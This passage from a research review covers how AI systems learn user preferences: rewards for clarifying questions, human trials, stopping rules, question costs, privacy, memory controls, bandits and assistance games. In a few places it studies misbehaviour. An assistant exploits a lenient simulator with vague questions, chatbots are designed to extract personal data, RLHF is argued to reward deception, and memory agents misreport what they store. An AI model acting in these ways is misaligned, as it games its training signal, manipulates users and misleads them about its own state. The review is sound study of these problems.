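The trained assistant learned to ask fairly broad questions, such as what the background should include. The simulated user was supposed to give at most one detail per answer, but 31% of its answers to the patient-trained assistant contained two or more hidden details. The simulated user almost never volunteered off-topic details, and the researchers conclude that the assistant was not simply exploiting the simulator. Still, part of the assistant's success may come from questions that drew out more details than the rules allowed. The vague-question exploit that Deng and colleagues observed is an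 extreme form of this.

Some users withhold facts on purpose. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, simulate people in legal cases who are reluctant to reveal facts that could harm them. A trained policy picks from a set of questioning strategies, and a language model words the question. If d measures how far the assistant's information is from the user's true information, the reward for each turn is

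r = (d before − d after) / d before

Dividing by the remaining distance keeps the reward from fading as the assistant gets close to the truth. But the rewards no longer cancel between turns as potential-based rewards do. An assistant that reduces the distance from 8 to 1 with one question earns 0.875, while one that goes from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1 earns 0.5 three times, for a total of 1.5. The formula favours drawing out facts slowly. Using the fall in log d would avoid this, since the total would depend only on the first and last distances. Either formula also rewards overcoming a user's reluctance, whatever the reason for it.

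The table compares these rewards with CURIO's grounded rewards.

| Method | Looks for | Must know in training | Rewards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURIO | Preferences and other user attributes | The user's true type | A more accurate belief | Knowing the type may not improve the reply |
| Deng and colleagues | Missing task facts | The text of the user's goal | A rise in the goal's probability | The scorer changes during training; a lenient simulator rewards vague questions |
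| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | Missing task facts | The correct answer, and whether the request is ambiguous | A rise in the answer's probability because of the reply | Misses answers that are useful only together; suffers from wrong replies by the simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both | The complete request, split into parts | Details revealed now, plus the expected later result | Counts all details equally; may overrate later questions |
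| Pranav M R and colleagues | Details of the desired result | The full description | The share of hidden details recovered | Counts all details equally; favours broad questions |
| RPS, Wang and colleagues | Facts the user withholds | All the relevant facts | The share of the remaining gap closed | Favours slow progress; puts pressure on reluctant users |
| CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues | Both | The user's goal and a reference result | The expected quality of the whole conversation | Rewards interaction for its own sake |

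All of these methods require information that only a simulation or a prepared dataset can provide. Using a goal or a result instead of the type makes a list of types unnecessary, but it still requires knowing what the user wanted.

### A preregistered trial with people

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their patient-trained assistant on people in a preregistered study. Each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained model, in random order, for a total of 456 rounds.

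In each round, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image generator to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. The assistant wrote the final description, and the generator produced one image from it. The researchers promised a bonus for close matches but paid it to everyone. They lowered the registered minimum session time from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three participants.

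A model measured the match by converting each image into a list of numbers and comparing it with the target. The match gain in the table is how much closer the final image was to the target than an image made from the participant's first prompt. A similar measure compares the written description with the photograph's full caption.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
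| Match gain, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 | Significant |
| Match gain, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 | Significant |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | Significant |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 | Significant for equal numbers of questions |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds | Not significant for equal numbers of questions |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 | Significant |

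The trained assistant roughly doubled the improvement in the image with about two fewer questions. It also did significantly better in two other comparisons, each between a text and an image.

Adjusting for the target photograph and the number of questions answered raises the advantage in image match from 0.0075 to 0.0141. The smaller figure better reflects what users would gain, because the training also reduces the number of questions asked. Both figures are small on a scale where identical images score 1, and the study did not ask people whether they could see the difference.

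Rounds with the trained assistant were 94 seconds shorter on average. The assistant asked two fewer questions, and each answered question added about 46 seconds, which accounts for the whole reduction. Among rounds with the same number of questions, the difference was 2 seconds and not significant. Participants read and wrote more words overall with the trained assistant, and the researchers did not measure mental effort.

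The trained assistant used fewer tokens, the researchers' measure of cost, both because it asked fewer questions and because it reasoned less before each one. Even with equal numbers of questions, it generated 1,420 fewer tokens per round.

It is unclear why people stopped sooner. The researchers suggest that participants felt they had communicated enough, which would be a success. Longer and broader questions could also have tired them. The better images make the first explanation more likely but don't rule out the second.

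The study tests which questions to ask, not when to ask, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them. Participants also had a fixed target in front of them, whereas a person who isn't sure what they want might find a broad question about the background much harder to answer.

### From simulated users to real ones

The trained assistant did better than the untrained one with both simulated users and people, but its lead was smaller with people. With impatient simulated users and the same limit on questions, it led by about 0.14 in description match and 0.04 in image match. With people, even the adjusted leads were only 0.034 and 0.014. One likely reason is that participants wrote detailed prompts, with a median of 74 words, which may have left less to discover. They also chose which details to leave out, whereas the training requests left out details at random.

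CollabLLM's benefits also carried over to people. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write documents with an anonymous assistant. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the untrained model prompted to ask questions, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from asking more questions.

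CollabLLM and the image assistant both learned from role-playing simulators, which seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' finding that their assistant learned nothing useful for real people from one. A simulator may need to be realistic only in the respects that training relies on, which would explain the difference. A language model can read the colour of a table from a caption about as well as a person can see it in a photograph. It is much worse at reproducing how people react to a draft, and such reactions matter in the open conversations that Suh and colleagues used for training, with judges' ratings as the reward. In their tests on real requests, the advantage of the more realistic simulator was largest in creative writing and role-playing, and not significant in mathematics and coding. This explanation fits the image task better than CollabLLM, which also improved document writing,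 although CollabLLM's training measured success against a reference document. The studies also differ in assistant size and training algorithm.

If this explanation is right, results for missing facts should carry over to real users more easily than results for preferences. A person usually knows which year they meant, and a simulator can state it. Preferences may be vague or form only when the person sees a draft. None of these human trials gave participants known preference types and tested whether the assistant inferred them.

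Using a larger model to role-play the user does not seem to solve the problem. Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from a stronger language model in that role. A larger model did help when they fine-tuned the simulator on real people's messages. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained assistant in 75.0% of comparisons on real requests, compared with 67.9% for the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator.

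Before a trial with people, testing an assistant with a simulator not used in its training is useful. Suh and colleagues' two assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator, but with the realistic simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

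## When a question is worth its cost

Participants in Pranav M R and colleagues' image study decided when the questions stopped, but an assistant usually has to decide this for itself. The standard rule is to ask as long as some question should improve the result by more than it costs the user in time, patience and disclosed information:

ask if VOI(q) − c(q) > 0 for some question q; otherwise act

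VOI(q) is the value of the information gained by asking question q, and c(q) is the cost of asking it, in the same units. VOI(q) depends on how many future tasks will use the answer. Researchers have mostly assumed c(q) rather than measured it.

### The same question at different stakes

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that follows this rule. At each turn, a language model estimates how likely each user goal is and how a user with that goal would answer each candidate question. The assistant asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and it acts once no question's value exceeds its cost.

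The stopping rule takes into account the consequences of a mistake, whereas a simpler assistant might ask until it is, say, 90% confident, whatever those consequences are. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, guessing the right animal earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. A question that raises the chance of being right by three percentage points is then worth asking for the diagnosis, where it adds 0.30 points on average, but not for the animal, where it adds 0.03.

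The assistant matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did badly when the cost per question was high, scoring −0.96 at a cost of 0.20, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, following the rule could not be worse on average than asking nothing, so the language model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) also measures the user's burden by the number of questions. Real questions differ a lot in how much they burden people.

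### What questions cost in attention

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score how much of the user's attention an assistant's questions take. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for example because the user had already answered it. A language model sets the two extra amounts. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of simulated customer-service conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. The amount added for questions not worth asking predicted their judgements almost as well by itself (73.6%), while question length did little better than chance (56.7%). The annotators only read the conversations, so they may have judged the effort differently from someone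 who had to answer.

The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask simulated customers. Without a limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per session on average.

| Most questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure because the models earned much of the reward without asking anything. Questions after the third added only 1.8 points of reward, on a scale of 100, per unit of the user's attention. A user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention is therefore better off with a limit of three questions.

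The right limit on questions also depends on how well a model asks them. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' rule, but it reduced neither the attention cost nor the number of poor questions. Their version compares information gain with a threshold and so does not account for the stakes, which may explain the result. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. Without the record, the same check made results slightly worse.

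But fewer questions are not always better. In the shopping tasks, models with no limit found only 31% of the requirements shoppers had kept back.

### How real people react

People will answer quite a few questions if the questions seem to be making progress. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, showed participants a product and had a search system find it by asking them questions they could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". For 53 participants, the system corrected any wrong answers behind the scenes. For another 48, it used their actual answers, 12% of which were wrong.

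| | Answers corrected | Actual answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Wrong answers led the system to ask more questions and choose less relevant ones. Fatigue therefore depended partly on the quality of the questions, which is consistent with the annotators' judgment that pointless questions were tiring. The participants were paid crowd workers, and people doing their own shopping might give up sooner.

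A typical answer took four or five seconds, compared with about 46 seconds per question in the image study, where people answered in their own words. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure even of the time they take.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

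Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and said that answering took little effort. But they spent less time reviewing each recommendation than the others did (55 seconds versus 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% versus 39%). For example, a user who has said they want to install the lock themselves might accept a suitable model without noticing that it will arrive a week late. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered, accepting 60% of those recommendations, than a fault elsewhere, where they accepted 43%.

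Some of the extra trust was justified, since the questions made the recommendations fit better and participants accepted more of the correct ones (76% against 61%). The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from that of a more personal reply. In either case, a satisfaction survey would not detect the unjustified trust. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of a reply that their questions covered, because users are likely to check those parts less.

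### Answers that pay off over many tasks

A question can fail the stopping rule on each task considered alone and still be worth asking. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of finding such questions Active Preference Acquisition. Suppose that asking about a user's seat preference costs 0.15 and that knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking produces a net loss of 0.10 over one booking, but a net gain of 0.05 over four. An assistant that considers only the current booking expects a loss of 0.10 each time, so it never asks.

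The *prospective value* of a preference m at task t counts all the later tasks up to the last one, T:

PPV(m) = E[ΔU(t+1, m) + … + ΔU(T, m)] − C(m)

ΔU(k, m) is how much knowing m would improve the result of task k. C(m) combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing the information. The user takes on this effort and risk once, while the benefit grows with each task that uses the answer.

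Wang and colleagues prove a proposition with three parts:

- If the gain from knowing a preference is below the cost at every task, a rule that considers only the current task never asks about it.
- The prospective value is positive exactly when the total gain exceeds the cost.
- If every relevant task brings the same gain g, asking pays when the expected number of such tasks exceeds C/g.

In the seat example, C/g is 3, so the question's total gain exceeds its cost from the fourth flight. As the researchers say, the proposition follows almost directly from the definitions. It is conditional, because the answer to another question can raise the gain. In one test case, asking about a user's favourite cuisine would have gained 0.070 at a cost of 0.075. Once the assistant knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, the gain rose to 0.095, and the assistant asked even under the current-task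 rule.

Their method estimates a question's prospective value by trying out the possible answers on three sample tasks of each kind, such as booking a flight or choosing a gift. It multiplies the average improvement by how often the user is likely to need that kind of task, then subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the question with the most value for its cost, recalculates after the answer, and stops when no question within the budget has a positive value.

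The researchers tested it on synthetic users with 27 attributes each. Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences were worth more than their cost and had a cost low enough to ask about. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were worth their cost only if the answers were reused. The table shows how many of these 198 each assistant learned, along with its net utility, which is total task reward minus the costs of asking and disclosure.

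| Assistant | Net utility, 10 tasks, all 180 users | Net utility, 20 tasks, 120 users with such preferences | Preferences learned that pay only through reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 6.289 | 12.437 | 0% |
| Asks everything | 4.918 | 12.153 | 100% |
| Considers the current task | 6.664 | 13.462 | 5.1% |
| Considers future tasks | 6.755 | 13.725 | 80.3% |
| Knows the answers and future tasks | 7.058 | 14.267 | 44.9% |

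Asking everything was worse than asking nothing over both 10 and 20 tasks. Considering future tasks raised net utility by 0.263 among the 120 users, which is statistically significant but only about 2% of the total. A large effect would be surprising, since each of these preferences adds less utility to any one task than asking about it takes away. Among all users over 10 tasks, the gain was 0.091 and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

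The assistant with perfect knowledge learned fewer than half of these preferences and still did best, so the new method evidently asks too many questions. The assistant with perfect knowledge also never needed to learn a preference before the first task that used it. An assistant can therefore wait until the first flight booking to ask about seats, as long as it counts the benefit to later flights when deciding whether to ask. The user is also more likely to see why the question matters then.

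These results depend on costs that the researchers chose, and on simulated users who never get annoyed. Predicting each user's future tasks gave practically the same net utility as assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely.

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can handle many tasks for the same person, so how far ahead to look is now a practical decision. A longer horizon makes more questions worthwhile, but only if the answers stay true. Suppose the seat preference has a 10% chance of changing between one flight and the next, and an outdated preference brings no benefit. The expected gain over four flights then falls from 0.20 to 0.17, just above the cost of 0.15. If the chance of a change is above one in three, the expected gain never reaches the cost, no matter how many flights follow.

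### Confirming, offering options and waiting

An assistant that is unsure about a preference has options besides asking an open question or simply answering. Dey and colleagues compared five strategies in their study of changing preferences. In their example, a user who likes savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries, which leaves it unclear whether her taste has changed. Later she says she now enjoys sweet things. The table shows which replies annotators preferred across the 500 dialogues, depending on how certain the preference was.

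| Reply | Preference established | Unclear | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adopts a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted a question about a preference they had already made clear. When the evidence was unclear, they were split almost evenly among preferring an open question, a request for confirmation and a choice of options, so an assistant could reasonably pick whichever is easiest to answer.

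The eight models tested had the most trouble with unclear preferences. In these cases, only 36.9% of their replies used a suitable strategy, and 59% mainly acted on the old preference. Showing the models examples of good replies did not solve this. It improved their choices by 4.7 percentage points when a preference had been overturned but worsened them by 3.4 points when it was established, which suggests that the models had merely become more cautious generally.

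Dey and colleagues then examined the internal activations of four open-weight models. A simple classifier could use them to identify whether the preference was established, unclear or overturned with 80.5% accuracy (chance would be 33.3%), and which strategy the model was about to use with 70% accuracy (chance would be 20%). But the two signals were almost unrelated, so the models may have represented the uncertainty without using it to choose a reply. The researchers therefore added a training reward for bringing the strategy shown in the activations closer to what people preferred in that situation. With this reward, 65.5% of replies were suitable, compared with 55.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning. Language models simulated the users and judged the replies, so this is not yet evidence that real users would notice the improvement.

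Being able to hedge also changes how much a question is worth. In the back-pain example, asking about clinical training raises the average reward from 0.75 to 0.90, so the question is worth 0.15. Suppose the assistant can also give both the plain and the technical version of the answer, which earns 0.85 from every user because each has to skip a part. Without a question, it should give both versions. If it asks, it should give only the plain version after a "no", but still give both after a "yes", because a "yes" leaves too much doubt. Asking then earns an average of 0.93, so the question is worth 0.08. An assistant whose stopping rule ignores hedged replies will ask too many questions.

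### Uncertainty about the person and about the moment

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that why an assistant is uncertain should determine what it does. Their example is a home assistant that controls the blinds. If it has little information about the person, it could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches their desk. If it has information about their habits but not the current situation, it could ask whether they are working at the screen now. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, it can wait for another reading.

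When an assistant should stop asking questions depends partly on how long the answers will stay useful. An answer about the person can help in many later conversations, and their combined benefit can justify the effort of asking. An answer about the moment must usually help enough in the current conversation to justify that effort.

Sometimes questions can't reveal a fixed preference because the user doesn't have one. Suppose an assistant has seen a user close the blinds on 10 of 20 sunny afternoons but has never observed the user with guests. It might estimate a 50% chance of closed blinds in both cases. If it started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, seeing the blinds closed on one more sunny afternoon would raise that estimate only to 52%, while seeing them closed once with guests present would raise the other to 67%. The assistant would therefore learn more from evidence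 about guests than from further evidence about sunny afternoons, which would mostly confirm that the user varies.

In the latter case, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant stop asking and choose the option that is easiest to reverse. The assistant can also learn from this choice, since the user may object. They don't test the proposal in an experiment, and an assistant would need good estimates of its own uncertainty to apply it.

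### A cost that falls on the user

A company has less reason to limit the personal information it collects than to avoid boring its users. Bored users leave, but if their information leaks or someone later uses it against them, much of the harm falls on the users. A developer who counts only time and patience in c(q) will therefore build an assistant that asks for too much personal information. A curiosity reward can make this worse because it increases with what the assistant learns, even if the information is sensitive.

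When Wang and colleagues had their assistant ignore the risk of disclosure, users' risk in the benchmark rose by about 60%, from 0.058 to 0.092. Users gained almost nothing in return, since total task reward changed by only 0.007, on a total of about 7.

An assistant cannot rely on users to notice a question's privacy risk and refuse to answer. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial with 502 participants. Chatbots designed to draw out personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective ones appealed to the social side of conversation, and participants considered them hardly riskier than the ordinary ones. The number of people who object to a question is therefore a poor measure of its privacy risk.

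Asking for less is the most direct safeguard. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much personal detail could be removed from a request before the reply got worse. Users could often disclose much less without affecting the result, especially with more capable models. But even leading models struggled to predict which details they needed, so an assistant's judgement that it needs a piece of information is a weak reason to ask for it. Developers can also set fixed limits, such as a list of subjects the assistant may not raise, and let users skip any question.

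### Letting users see and correct their profile

Users can correct what an assistant has inferred about them only if they can see it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, an interface that shows a chatbot's inferences about the user, such as their gender, and its confidence in each inference as a percentage. The user can correct an entry, and the chatbot then rewrites its reply. This could let the assistant ask fewer questions, because checking a profile and fixing one mistake may take less effort than confirming every entry in conversation.

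Some products already offer part of this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT stores what users ask it to remember and what it infers is relevant, and that users can review, change or delete these memories. EU data protection law also lets people request a copy of the personal data a platform holds about them. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes legally requiring companies to make an agent's memory open to inspection and editing, and preventing them from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu.

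Asking the assistant to forget something is less dependable. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems with 100 requests to delete a memory and 164 to change one, counting only facts the agent had shown it could recall. Most requests failed. The agents' descriptions of what they had stored could also be incomplete or wrong, so users need controls that act directly on the stored entries.

Deleting an entry may not be enough if the assistant can infer it again. For example, an assistant might infer that a user is formal because they asked for definitions. If the user deletes the entry "formal" but the assistant keeps the record of that request, it will make the same inference at the next update. To prevent this, the assistant has to delete the evidence as well, or store an instruction not to draw that conclusion again.

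## Learning about the user by acting

An assistant can also learn about its user without asking questions. When it recommends something, writes a draft or shows two options, the user's reaction is evidence of their type, and the user may also get something useful. Whether this is better than asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how honestly people would react to it.

### Trying a plan instead of asking

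In the earlier example, four user types are equally likely, plan X suits only type A, and plan Y suits B, C and D. This time the assistant recommends a plan every day, and each suitable recommendation earns 1. If it spends the first day asking whether the user is type A, it earns 0 that day and knows the right plan from then on. If it instead recommends Y and hears whether Y suited the user, it learns the same thing, because Y fails only for type A, and it earns 0.75 on average that day.

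Now suppose an unsuitable plan lowers the user's payoff by L. Trying Y earns 0.75 − 0.25L on the first day, so it is better than asking when L is below 3. If the question itself lowers the payoff by c, the limit rises to 3 + 4c.

This high limit depends on the first day having value of its own. If the user needs only one plan, trying Y and switching if necessary earns 1 − 0.25L, while asking first earns 1 − c. Trying is better only if L is below 4c, which is 0.2 when c is 0.05. A music service that plays one song after another can therefore experiment, but an assistant that books a single holiday should usually ask.

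The assistant also has more reason to ask when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose an unsuitable plan leaves the user with nothing for the next n days. This adds n to the loss from the mistake, so trying is better only if L is below 3 − n. If more than three days follow, the assistant should ask even if the mistake does no other harm.

Feedback can be unreliable too. Suppose half of type-A users politely say Y was fine whenever they receive it, but would answer a direct question truthfully. Then one in seven users who say "fine" has the wrong plan and keeps getting it. With two days left, the limit on L falls from 3 to 1. With more than six days left, asking first is better even if a wrong plan does no harm.

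### Three rules for what to try

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns only from the results of the ones it chooses. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option.

A greedy assistant chooses whatever looks best now. *Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. In practice, the assistant draws a type at random from its belief and acts as if the user were that type. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a third rule, which minimises

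(expected loss)² / information gained

The loss is the shortfall on the current turn, and the information is the expected reduction in entropy about which option is best. The rule may randomise between two options, but in the cases below a single option has the lowest ratio.

The table applies the ratio to the four types, with L set to 0. In the second case, each type needs its own plan, and a generic plan earns 0.5 with every type.

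| Case | First move | Expected loss | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X suits A, Y suits the rest | Try Y | 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 0.08 |
| | Try X | 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.69 |
| | Ask whether the user is type A | 1 | 0.81 bits | 1.23 |
| One plan for each type | Try one of the four plans | 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.69 |
| | Give the generic plan | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| | Ask which type the user is | 1 | 2 bits | 0.50 |

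In the first case, the greedy and information-directed rules both try Y. Posterior sampling tries X a quarter of the time, which earns less and provides no more information. If the penalty for a mistake is L, the information-directed rule switches to asking when L exceeds 3, as it should, because all three moves provide the same information.

In the second case, the greedy assistant always gives the generic plan, since all users react to it the same way. Posterior sampling never asks a question, because a question is never the best reply to a user of known type. It tries the four plans one by one and fails 1.5 times on average before it finds the right one. The information-directed rule gives up one turn to ask and then makes no mistakes.

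Showing a user several options can reveal their type, as a question would. In another example by Russo and Van Roy, a shop displays several products to a customer of unknown type. Posterior sampling guesses a type and displays only products for it. The information-directed rule displays products for different types and learns from which one the customer picks. With 100 types and five products per display, it needs at most about 20 displays to identify the type if the customer's choices are clear, whereas posterior sampling needs on the order of 100.

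Russo and Van Roy also show how a bonus for learning about the user can lead to worse choices. In their example, a shop can display its whole range, and doing so is always best. The first sale reveals the customer's favourite product. If the range is large enough, a rule that adds a bonus for any information about the customer's tastes will then leave the favourite out of the display to find out the customer's second choice. The information-directed rule gives no weight to learning the second choice, because it has no bearing on what to display.

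An assistant using the information-directed rule plans only one turn ahead, but it still values information that becomes useful later. Suppose a familiar option works half the time, and a new one works either 75% or 25% of the time, with at most a one in four chance that it works 75% of the time. One success cannot make the new option look better than the familiar one, so an assistant that values information only by how much it improves the next choice will never try it. An assistant using the information-directed rule sometimes will, and Russo and Van Roy prove that its average regret per turn shrinks towards zero.

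### Personas and hotels

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule to choose how an assistant should behave. Its system, ID-TAP, starts with 400 personas, or short descriptions of a style and set of priorities. The personas come from the user's past interactions, so ID-TAP isn't designed for new users.

For each request, the system runs ten rounds. In each round, a neural network picks the persona it predicts the user will like best, the "champion". The system then picks a challenger using the ratio of the squared predicted gap in quality to the expected fall in uncertainty about the ranking. The assistant writes a reply in each persona, the user chooses one, and the system updates its estimates. After the last round, the assistant writes the final reply in the persona with the highest estimate.

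Across seven benchmarks with simulated choices, a language model preferred ID-TAP's final reply to a generic one 83.6% of the time. The next best method, based on posterior sampling, reached 79.3%. ID-TAP's choice of challenger accounted for only a small part of its performance. On three benchmarks, replacing the challenger with a random persona lowered a score on a 0-to-1 scale by 0.005 to 0.020, while collecting all the comparisons at random lowered it by 0.12 to 0.17.

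The simulated feedback may have been too noisy for a clever choice to matter much. One of the two simulations scored each reply by how much its wording overlapped with a reference text, and the better reply won with probability σ(difference in scores). A reply that scored 0.1 higher would win just 52.5% of the time. Over ten rounds, a real user would also have to read 20 replies before getting the final one, and the experiments do not account for that effort. Mao and colleagues have not yet tested the system with people or proved a guarantee for it.

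Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, prove guarantees for a system that learns from users' requests and from how satisfied they are with each recommendation. The "proactive queries" in the title are these requests, such as "cheap and clean hotel", not questions from the assistant. The system treats each request as a ranking of the things that matter most to the user.

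Requests alone are not enough to learn what a user prefers, because they reveal only how much more one thing matters than another. Suppose one hotel scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.7 for both. A user who gives price a weight of 1 and cleanliness a weight of 0 prefers the first hotel, by 0.9 to 0.7. A user with weights of 2 and 1 prefers the second, by 2.1 to 1.9. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, both users make the same requests equally often because their weights differ by the same amount. They prove that a system relying only on requests can keep misjudging which option a user prefers indefinitely.

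Their algorithm, MO-PQUCB, uses the requests to estimate relative weights and the satisfaction ratings to fix the absolute level. It then recommends the option with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. With N users and T rounds, regret grows as

N √(T log T)

compared with N √T log T for an earlier method without requests. The improvement is a factor of √log T, which is about 3 for 20,000 rounds if we ignore constants.

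Cao and colleagues also allow for requests that the system misunderstands. If at least half are corrupted in the worst possible way, no method can reliably recover the user's weights from them. When fewer than half are corrupted, their modified algorithm checks for requests that are inconsistent with the rest and relies more on ratings as errors become more common.

The method had the lowest regret in simulations based on hotel and beer reviews, and a modified version still did best with 20% of requests corrupted. The hotel test had ten users, 62 hotels and 20,000 rounds, with a full ranking of six criteria in every round. Real users would not book that many hotels, so the guarantee is more relevant to long-running services than to a first conversation.

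### A goal that only the user knows

Unlike bandit rules, which treat the user as a source of feedback, an *assistance game* treats the user as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The robot starts with a belief about what the reward depends on and sees what the person does.

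Asking, waiting and acting are then all ways to pursue the same reward. This implies the standard rule for when to ask a question, and it explains why waiting is valuable when the user is about to reveal the answer anyway. Learning already increases that reward to the extent that it helps the user, so the assistant needs no separate curiosity reward.

The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But the robot might take this as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they care about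 both and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The main alternative is to learn the reward first and act on it afterwards, with a separate module for each step. Rohin Shah, first author of a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, contrasted the two designs on the podcast TalkRL. In the four-type example, a system that learns first would spend the first day asking and miss the 0.75 it could have earned by trying Y. It might also ask questions to tell B from C, which makes no difference to the plan. An assistant that plans its learning and its actions together avoids both problems.

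Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF can reward an assistant for deceiving people, because the reward depends on what they approve of. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's real goal, so an assistant gains nothing by only appearing to achieve it. In practice, this training needs a simulator that contains the real goal.

### Building houses without asking

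Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each wrong change loses one. The grid has 1,100 positions and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but it can't send messages, so it has to learn the plan by watching and acting.

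Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Like an assistant that never asks, it had only one noisy reward from which to learn both how to infer the goal and how to use what it inferred.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing moves. Its neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to test possible moves. The network also learns to imitate the moves that the search selects. Training checks the goal predictions against the true plan, as with a grounded reward, but uses the result only to train the predictor. The assistant earns no reward for accurate predictions, so it gains nothing by making the user easier to predict.

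The table shows the results with a simulated builder and houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best modified version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

People then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, because when someone broke one or two wrong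 blocks, it removed others like them.

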